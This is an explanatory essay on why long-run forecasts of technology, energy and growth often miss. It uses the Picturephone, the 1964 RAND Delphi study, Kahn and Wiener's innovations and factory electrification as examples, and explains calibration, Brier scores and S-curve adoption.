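# Why long-run forecasts of technology and politics go wrong, and why change often comes later than expected

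## What it means for a change to arrive late

Long-run forecasting means predicting what technology, the economy or politics will look like ten or more years ahead. Governments and companies do it whenever they plan something long-term, such as a telephone network or an arms treaty. Many of their forecasts put a change years or decades too early, and others put it too late. It is an open question whether the premature forecasts form a real pattern or are just the ones people enjoy remembering.

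The forecast for the video telephone is a well-documented failure. In 1969, Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, predicted that before 2000 the Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a small screen, would "displace today's means of communication" and make many trips unnecessary. He made the prediction in his introduction to *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the laboratory's journal. He had some evidence, because 41 sets had been running in Westinghouse's offices in Pittsburgh and New York since February of that year and, by Bell Labs' own account, the users were enthusiastic. AT&T launched the service in July 1970 and thought that a million sets might be in use by 1980. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*, use in Chicago peaked at 453 sets in early 1973, and AT&T halted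 the project by the middle of that year.

### Three things "arrival" can mean

How late the video telephone was depends on what counts as its arrival. If arrival means a working invention, it was not late. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* dates the prototype to the late 1950s, and visitors to the New York World's Fair could see one in 1964.

Arrival can also mean that a useful product exists, one that people will pay for and keep using. The 1970 Picturephone cost $160 a month plus a charge per minute, and its users could see only the few other people who had one. Useful products came decades later, when people's computers and phones already had cameras and could run services like Skype. Even then, Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010) reported that only 19% of American adults had ever tried a video call.

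Arrival can also mean that society has changed. By April 2021, 81% of Americans had talked with others by video since the pandemic began, and one in five did so about once a day or more, according to Pew Research Center's *How the internet and technology shaped Americans’ personal experiences amid COVID-19*. A forecast in 1960 of a working video telephone within the decade was therefore right, but a forecast that most people would be using one by 1980 was about forty years too early. Molnar went further and predicted that it would displace other means of communication. That had not happened even by 2021, when more people credited text messages (71%) and voice calls (65%) than video calls (59%) with helping them stay in touch.

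Change can also come late because the technology itself isn't ready. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it; his text appears in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The forecast failed because the programs were not good enough, and it didn't depend on customers buying anything or changing a habit. An explanation of the Picturephone's failure based on price and habit therefore doesn't explain the delay in chess, and it would be a mistake to group the two together as "things take longer than expected".

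Some forecasts are too vague for anyone to tell which event they refer to. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Something like the internet was growing from the late 1960s onward, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Gradual changes always have this problem. Somebody has to pick a threshold, such as use by half of all adults, ideally before knowing the answer.

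### A date and a distribution over dates

Molnar and Simon each gave a single date without a probability. "Before 2000" might mean "almost certainly by 2000" or "2000 is my best guess", and a miss counts much more heavily against the first. A probability distribution over dates removes the ambiguity by giving the chance that the change will have happened by each year. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 had put the chance of mass video calling at 10% by 1980, 50% by 2000 and 90% by 2040. The median is 2000, the date by which the change is as likely as not to have happened. If mass video calling still hadn't arrived in 2001, that would not discredit the forecast, because the forecaster had given that outcome an even chance.

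A single late arrival proves very little, because half of all changes will come after the median date even if forecasters' medians are well calibrated. Showing that changes are systematically late requires a set of forecasts that nobody selected for their outcomes, in which clearly more than half of the changes came late. With twenty independent forecasts, well-calibrated medians would produce ten late arrivals on average, and fifteen or more only about 2% of the time. But real forecasts are rarely independent. People writing in the same decade share the same hopes, and one recession can delay a dozen products at once, so the evidence has to be stronger than this calculation suggests.

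The distribution of possible arrival dates can also mislead, because a change cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. An event with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year has a 5% chance of happening in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. The chance that it still has not happened after n years is 0.95^n, which drops below one half during the fourteenth year, so the median arrival falls in that year. The average wait is longer, at twenty years, because a few very long waits pull it up. The most likely single year is the first, since the event can happen in a later year only if it has not happened in any of the years before.

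Forecasters who agree completely about the odds could publish different dates. If one names the most likely year, the event will come later 95% of the time, and the forecaster will look far too optimistic even though nothing is wrong with their estimate of the odds. If another publishes the median, the event will come later than forecast half the time, and the late misses will be larger on average than the early ones.

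A constant hazard also means that after fourteen years without the change, the median arrival date is still about fourteen years away. Forecasters who keep placing a technology the same distance in the future, as in the old joke, are sometimes mistaken, but their belief can also be consistent. Few hazards are constant, though. The rate for video calling must have been close to zero in the 1970s, and it climbed as cameras spread through phones and computers.

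### How to score a forecast

Before looking at the details of a case, a forecaster can check the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases. People tend to skip this step. Conversable Economist's *The planning fallacy or how I ever get anything done* (2021) describes how people underestimate the time a task will take, including scientists and writers who could learn from years of their own missed schedules, and engineers estimating repair times for power stations.

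Molnar's own essay contained a comparable case. Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone in 1876, but Molnar noted that people still communicated over distances mainly by letter and telegram around 1919, more than forty years later. He gave the Picturephone about thirty years from its launch. One case is a poor base rate, and Molnar could have replied that the telephone companies had to string their wires from nothing, whereas the Picturephone would run largely over existing wires. People usually agree that base rates matter but disagree about which cases are comparable.

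Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Calibration can't be measured without stated probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasts often omit the probability or use words like "possibly" instead. Good calibration is also easy to achieve on its own, for example by giving 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin.

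The Brier score rewards forecasters for giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 as well as for being calibrated. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. If nine out of ten such forecasts come true, the average is 0.09. If only five do, it is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time. Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

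A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. Weather forecasters will score better than people who forecast revolutions, because they have richer data. One simple benchmark, which is surprisingly hard to beat, is the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are. Suppose forecasters are asked every year for fifty years whether most adults will take up video calls that year, and the answer is yes exactly once. Someone who says 0% every time gets a Brier score of 0.02. Someone who says 2% every time, which is the correct hazard rate for one event in fifty years, gets 0.0196. The difference is negligible, even though the no-change forecaster ruled out the change in the year it happened. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score on rare changes and be useless for predicting them, and one who tries to name the year will usually score worse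 than one who never tries.

### Amara's law

The best-known generalisation about forecasts of technology comes from Roy Amara (1925–2007), an engineer and long-time president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It is that we "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run, in the wording of a colleague's obituary for Boing Boing, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008).

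Its origin is unclear. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told the science writer Matt Ridley that Amara had voiced the idea long before Saffo met him, and that the first instance is probably in some report from the 1960s or 1970s (*We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*). Saffo also traced vaguer versions back to the early 1900s. Bill Gates published a variant in 1996, with two years as the short run and ten as the long run. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, lists it as the first use of that formulation. Amara was uncomfortable with having a law named after him, and regarded the idea as an observation.

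Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column the economist Shane Greenstein wrote for the magazine IEEE Micro in 2026, offers an explanation for why the error changes direction. It attributes the early disappointment to friction. Engineers build a product in a laboratory where everyone agrees on the problem, but the product then has to get through a customer's purchasing department, compatibility checks, staff training and quiet resistance from people who already have a routine. MP3 compression had solved the technical problem of sending music over a network, but there were no licences and no workable way to pay, so the early result was the file-sharing service Napster and a legal fight.

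The later surprise comes from the accumulated work of thousands of firms, which try things, copy what works and build missing pieces that combine in ways no single firm planned. In music, a better audio format with tidier licensing came first, then the iPod and iTunes, and eventually subscription streaming, which reorganised how people produce, find and pay for music. Greenstein traces both errors to the same habit of looking at the technology and neglecting the economic system it enters.

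Friction is a plausible explanation for the delay between a working invention and a changed society. It doesn't explain delays before the invention works, which is where Simon went wrong. Greenstein writes that friction causes delay, not failure. That is true of digital music and the internet, but all the examples are technologies that succeeded, which is why they come to mind. If friction made a technology fail, forecasters who expected it to spread would be too optimistic in the long run as well as the short run.

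The law does not define when the short run ends. While a technology disappoints, a believer can say that it is still early, and once it exceeds expectations, that the long run has begun. Almost any successful technology will therefore fit the law if we can choose the dividing line afterwards. Ridley does give numbers. He says people expect too much in the first ten years and too little in the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. He supports this with anecdotes but no count of cases. One anecdote, a good example of expecting too little, is the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. But the Picturephone fits only the first half of the law. AT&T's forecasts for 1980 were far too high, and Molnar's expectations for the year 2000 and after were also too high.

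Amara's law is best treated as a maxim that still needs testing. A fair test would set the measure and the time horizons in advance and include forecasts about technologies that failed. Very little of the debate has involved tests like this. Muehlhauser found that people on both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting list a few examples that support their view, either prescient forecasts or terrible ones. Researchers can avoid choosing examples by outcome if they score whole collections of old forecasts, though vague wording and missing probabilities are problems there too.

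## Old forecasts of technology, energy and growth, scored decades later

Researchers have checked every forecast they could in old books and reports. The share they counted as correct ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in their scoring rules. Two documents from the 1960s show how forecasters arrived at their dates and how hard it is to score the forecasts afterwards.

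### The RAND panels of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked 82 people to predict when events would happen, up to fifty years ahead. The study took place at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, and 35 of the 82 were RAND staff. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. In the method, known as Delphi, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, reads a summary of everyone's answers and then answers again, so rank and eloquence count for less than they would in a meeting. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart.

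The science panel first listed 49 breakthroughs that were both needed and feasible. In the next round, each expert divided the probability of each breakthrough among a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave the breakthrough a 50% chance of happening. They reported the median of those years and the range covering the middle half. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the range was 1972 to 1988. In later rounds, they told the panel what the majority thought and asked dissenters for their reasons.

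When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the range of the panel's answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. But some of the disagreement had been about wording. As they rewrote the question about when personality-changing drugs would be in widespread use, the panel's median date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. They conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

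Gordon and Helmer combined the medians into pictures of the future. By 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, and astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars, and controlled fusion would be a source of energy. None of this had happened by 2000. The space panel did better on the near future. It expected global satellite communications in 1968, and the Intelsat network provided them in 1969. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below a simple extrapolation of past growth, but there were about 6.1 billion. The forecast was too low because population growth slowed later than the panel expected.

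Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the RAND forecasts as part of a larger study for Open Philanthropy. Only about one in six succeeded (the tables give both 10 and 11 as the total). If a forecast gave a single date, the event had to occur within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that date, so a 20-year forecast could miss by up to six years. If it gave a range, the event had to fall within it.

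These rules are strict for experts who were openly unsure. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, so an event with even odds of happening by 1984 would have had a 90% chance by 2000. If the probabilities followed a lognormal curve, a bell shape stretched towards late dates, even perfectly calibrated experts would see only about half of the events occur within 30% of the horizon on either side of the 50% year. One in six is still far below half, but half is a fairer benchmark than 100%.

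Some of the scoring is also doubtful. A RAND forecast that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984 puzzled Mullins's researchers, because the bazooka had existed since 1942. But the full item in the RAND list describes cheap, silent plastic projectiles that a soldier lights with a match, not a bazooka. Gordon and Helmer had left those details out of their summary of the world of 1984.

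### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations as very likely in the last third of the century. Kahn and Wiener included an innovation if "a responsible opinion can be found" that it was very likely by 2000, and usually long before. They added that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They did not run a panel or date each item separately.

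Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate all 100 forecasts. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the eight judges came from industry and universities and used a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The highest-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest-rated. According to the abstract on Bell Labs' website, more than 55–60% of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century.

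This is good evidence that the innovations came later than forecast, because Albright scored the whole list and the deadline was generous. How badly it reflects on Kahn and Wiener depends on how confident they were. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 in favour. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each item on the main list should have been above 83%. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. But Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which some readers may accept as a defence.

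### Why the hit rates disagree

Other collections of forecasts scored much lower or much higher. In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues applied the same 30% rule as Mullins to about 300 technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that they counted 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead as successes, but only 14% of those with longer horizons. Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists mark a different set of 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, which scored 76%. The statements came from five works of the 1990s and around 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel.

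| Scoring | Forecasts checked | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | A good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, at least 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon, or inside a stated range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology by 2020 | A proven system, a product on sale or experimental use, anywhere in the world | 76% (average score, with partial credit) |

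Kott and Perconti count an early arrival as a success, whereas the 30% rule counts it as a failure. They also check only whether the technology exists and deliberately ignore how widely it has spread. By their standard, the Picturephone had arrived as soon as AT&T put it on sale. We can therefore learn little from their result about whether armies or societies changed on time.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) reports an accuracy of 76% or better, depending on the definition. Kott and Perconti made the forecasts clearer before scoring them, by dropping vague statements and turning conditional ones ("if sufficient progress is made") into plain assertions. Some forecasts predicted that a technology would not be available, such as laser weapons on ground or air platforms, and these were correct if nothing happened. They also didn't count technologies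 that arrived without a forecast, which they regard as a serious gap.

Mullins and Fye's team used the same rule but disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate with distance. Mullins found no decline: 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, 33% of those for 11–20 years ahead and 36% of those beyond 20. This result needs caution because the allowance grows with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count. The choice of documents also matters a great deal. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extrapolated measured trends, got 19 of 28 forecasts right. Mullins ranks such trend analysis (48% success) well above expert opinion (16%), but all the expert-opinion forecasts came from the RAND report, so nobody can tell whether the Delphi method or this particular set of questions caused the low success rate.

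The reviews agree most clearly that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those in other fields. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright explains that computing already had a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend. The economist John Kay similarly argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than occurred, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Some forecast technologies were also possible but unwanted,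 such as the automated grocery store, which is Kay's example.

### Energy use and economic growth

Scoring a forecast of a quantity doesn't require judging whether an invention has arrived. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts of total US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules, almost double the actual figure. A revision in 1975 still gave 172, and a well-known economic model in 1979 gave 168. In a government survey of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, actual use was at the very bottom of the range.

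The pre-embargo forecast extended an exponential trend of 3.6% growth a year, after decades in which energy use had risen in step with the economy. The oil shocks broke that link, as Americans found ways to produce more with less energy. Failure to foresee the shocks doesn't explain why the 1979 model overshot by more than 60%, since it came out six years after the first shock and assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000. Craig and colleagues cite an analysis attributing such errors to the models' inability to let technology improve in response to events.

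A forecast can also be right by accident. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future predicted US energy use for 1980 almost exactly, because it underestimated growth before the 1973 oil embargo and overestimated it afterwards, and the two errors cancelled out. Its middle projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, which was 37% too high, so a researcher who checked only the 1980 figure would have overrated the method.

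These forecasts support the idea that change comes late if we look at energy demand, but not if we look at efficiency. Demand grew more slowly than expected, so anyone planning nuclear plants for the demand expected in 2000 was too early. Efficiency improved sooner and further than almost anyone expected. Both describe the same forecasting error, so a tally of early and late changes could count it as either.

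Economic growth has also fallen short of forecasts. In *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara (2019) used surveys of professional forecasters covering 38 economies that produce about 90% of world output. Ten-year forecasts of global growth were too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Three-year forecasts were too high by 0.7 points. If growth falls 1.2 points short every year for a decade, the economy ends up about 11% smaller than forecast.

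The eleven years are much weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would be, because all the ten-year forecasts date from 1998 to 2008 and the global financial crisis and slow recovery affected most of the outcomes. But bad luck explains only part of the error. The forecasters' average long-term forecast rose from 3% to 3.4% between 1998 and 2007, and Kose and colleagues find that forecasts tend to rise when recent growth has been strong.

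Simple statistical models can do reasonably well at such distances if they give a range. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested several on about a century of data from 23 countries. The simplest predicts that future growth will equal its past average, and puts a 68% chance on the outcome falling within

σ × √(1/h + 1/T)

of that average, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, h the number of years ahead and T the number of years of data. With σ at 3 percentage points and a century of data, the margin is about 1 point for average growth over ten years and half a point over fifty, because booms and slumps cancel out. For growth, the typical country's outcomes fell inside the ranges of several models about 68% of the time. Countries varied widely around that figure, however, and for interest rates most of the models'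 ranges were too narrow.

### How much the records can teach

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for his review of long-range forecasting, concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of these records, partly because of vague wording and missing probabilities. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available". This was already true in 1964 if it means vaccines against several diseases, and is still false if it means one vaccine against everything.

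Even a precise forecast is hard to grade without a baseline. In 1972 forecasters predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The 30% rule counts this as a success because it allows a 28-year forecast to miss by about eight years. But extending the existing trend might have done as well, and Muehlhauser found that such comparisons are usually missing. Mullins compared forecasts with random guesses and reported that every forecasting method beat them, but Muehlhauser did not find that benchmark convincing.

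Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since most of the exercises had no plan for checking the results. Some forecasters even had an incentive to be inaccurate. According to Craig and colleagues, the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 forecast of electricity demand to sell nuclear power plants. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which includes 25-year forecasts, avoids many of these faults by using precise questions and stated probabilities.

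Organisations can keep better records of their own predictions. By March 2022 Open Philanthropy had scored 743 predictions by its staff and found no clear relationship between their accuracy and how far ahead they looked. It says this finding applies only to the predictions its staff choose to make, and people may choose easier questions about distant dates.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He commissioned the research group Arb to collect and score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right on a little under half of the predictions that Arb could settle, and Heinlein did much worse. Karnofsky argued that this was respectable for people who often wrote casually about distant dates, and that it gave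 no reason to dismiss careful long-range forecasting.

The blogger Dan Luu replied that the scoring was too generous, and found much lower accuracy among a different group of well-known futurists. The choice of writers is also a problem, because Asimov and Clarke are famous partly for their predictions and may well have done better than their forgotten contemporaries. The review undermines the claim that long-range prediction always fails, but a hit rate of nearly half is weak evidence of skill when nobody knows how hard the predictions were.

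### Missing late arrivals and famous failures

Mullins reports that long-term forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late. But Mullins measures each date error from the year the event happened, which leaves out forecast events that have not happened. This omission, which statisticians call censoring, removes the longest delays, so the finding does not rule out a tendency for change to arrive late.

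Suppose forecasters in 1980 predict that each of 100 technologies will arrive in 2000. Thirty arrive in 1995, another 30 in 2005 and the remaining 40 in 2030. A researcher who collects arrival dates in 2010 finds 60 of them, half five years early and half five years late, so the average error is zero. By 2030 all 100 have arrived, 70 of them late, and the average delay is 12 years.

The researcher could have avoided part of this mistake. By 2010 the 40 missing technologies were certain to be late, though nobody knew by how much. Counting them as late would have given the correct share of late arrivals, 70%. Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's list this way, counting everything that had not arrived by 2000 as a miss, and the result is much clearer evidence of lateness than Mullins's average.

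Memory distorts the picture in the opposite direction. Suppose people in 2030 remember half of the forecasts that missed by thirty years, but only one in ten of those that missed by five. They remember 20 of the large misses and 6 of the small ones, of which 3 were early and 3 late. Of the 26 technologies they remember, 23 were late, and the average delay was 23 years, almost twice the true figure.

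Lists of old forecasts also leave out the changes that nobody predicted. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their study could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs, since it asked experts to date developments they could already imagine. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives wireless telephony as an example of a technology whose success surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. Such a technology arrives earlier than forecasters expected, but if nobody predicted a date for it, it isn't counted in the totals and can't offset late developments such as a Moon base.

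## Electric motors and computers: why productivity gains came decades late

A technology can work and spread for decades before it does much for the economy. An American manufacturer probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in about 1883, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s. Computers seemed to follow the same course. They were common in offices by the 1980s, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

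The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous. He wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said they saw dynamos, which generate electric power, "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In his view, a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms have made complementary investments in new buildings, machines, skills and ways of organising work, which take decades.

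Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises when firms get more out of the workers and machines they already have.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Most nineteenth-century factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, workers spent a lot of time oiling the shafts and tightening belts, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

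Thomas Edison began selling electric power from central stations in the early 1880s. At first, factory owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s some firms adopted "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could now shut down an idle department or bring related machines together. Factories typically used 20–25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so this cut total costs by less than 1%, and anyone who considered only the power bill had good reason to expect little from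 electric motors.

The larger gains came from the "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move materials through the space that shafts and belts had filled. The light was better, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so firms could also build lighter, single-storey plants where materials moved through in a line (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). By 1901 manufacturers were often reporting 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

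### Technological presbyopia

Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive long before most factories had it. At a technical meeting in 1904, G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. According to Devine, unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926.

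In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) calls this kind of error "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age. Enthusiasts see the distant goal clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When early results disappoint, other people make the opposite mistake and dismiss the technology as hype. Dunn was right about where factories were heading, but "soon" was too optimistic.

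Factories were slow to adopt electric power partly because the old plants still worked. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's argument that it was unprofitable to replace serviceable plants built for steam and water power. A firm that needed a new factory anyway could compare an electric design with a steam one, but a firm that already had a steam factory had to weigh the gains from electricity against the whole cost of a new building. It therefore often waited until it expanded or the old plant wore out.

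Another problem was that toolmakers had designed the machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend. Unit drive also required more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as a single motor driving the same group of machines. Each separate motor had to meet its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to meet the group's average load.

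Cheap power also came late. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which small firms often could not afford to do. By 1919, utilities supplied the power for 57% of the capacity. David reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Even with cheap power, architects and engineers had to work out the details for each industry and site, and it took years to train enough of them.

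### The S-curve

The spread of a technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as suppliers improve the product and users learn from one another, and slows again when only the hardest cases remain. The usual mathematical version is the logistic curve, in which the share of users at time t is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the date at which the share reaches one half and k sets the speed. On this curve the odds, meaning the share that has switched divided by the share that has not, grow by the same factor every year.

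Suppose the electric share of factory power was 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919. The odds, meaning the ratio of electric to non-electric power, rose from 1/19 to 1. That is a 19-fold increase in twenty years, so the annual growth rate k is ln 19 / 20, or about 0.147. At a 90% share, the odds are 9. At the same growth rate, a ninefold increase from 1919 takes ln 9 / 0.147, or about fifteen years, so the share should reach 90% in 1934.

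Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) contains horsepower figures that can be used to check this. The last column of the table shows values from a logistic curve drawn through the actual shares for 1899 and 1919. The curve would reach 90% in about 1932.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
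| 1899 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 25% | 19% |
| 1919 | 53% | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% | 84% |
| 1939 | 86% | 96% |

The dates in the simple example are about right, but factories finished electrifying more slowly than the curve implies, and the electric share was still below 90% in 1939. The Depression may explain some of this, since firms built few new plants in the 1930s. But growth had been slowing for decades. On a logistic curve, the odds (the electric share divided by the non-electric share) grow by the same factor every decade. In factories, they rose about 18-fold in the 1890s, 6.5-fold in the 1900s, 3.5-fold in the 1910s, 3.2-fold in the 1920s and only 1.7-fold in the 1930s.

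A forecaster in 1899 could have fitted such a curve only to the shares for 1889 and 1899. The curve would have put the electric share at 48% in 1909 and at 90% by 1917, more than twenty years too early. Early growth is fast partly because it starts from almost nothing and because the first firms to adopt are those that can switch most easily.

The horsepower figures may also overstate how far electrification had gone. The unit drive needed so much spare motor capacity that a factory adopting it added more electric horsepower to the total than its motors' workload would suggest.

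### The surge of the 1920s

Gradual adoption alone would delay the productivity gains. If every factory saves the same amount by converting, productivity across the economy grows fastest when the most factories are converting, around the middle of the S-shaped adoption curve. David notes that growth peaks slightly after the halfway mark, because average costs have already fallen by then and the same saving is a larger percentage of what remains.

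American factories passed the halfway mark in electrification at about the time their productivity growth sped up. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. According to Devine, manufacturers produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half.

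One piece of evidence that motors caused the surge is that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, as one would expect from a technology that almost every factory could use. Industries that electrified more also tended to see larger gains in output per unit of capital, and this correlation strengthened over the decade. David linked the surge to the spread of "secondary" motors, which drove tools on the factory floor. He used them as a proxy for the unit drive because nobody had collected comprehensive data on which drive system factories used.

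A rough calculation suggests that electric motors alone did not cause the rise in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Some early adopters reported that the unit drive raised output by 30% from the same inputs. Even if every factory had switched during the decade and gained as much, manufacturing productivity would have risen by only 30%, whereas the estimates that David and Wright use put the rise at 76%. Plants designed around motors may have gained more, but the gap is large.

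David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly line was also spreading. Britain electrified rapidly, but training and employment changed differently there, and manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

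Some economists doubt that electricity played such a large role. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* re-estimates US productivity from 1899 to 1941, finds many separate sources of innovation, and rejects the idea that growth spread from one dominant technology such as electricity. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus from electric power.

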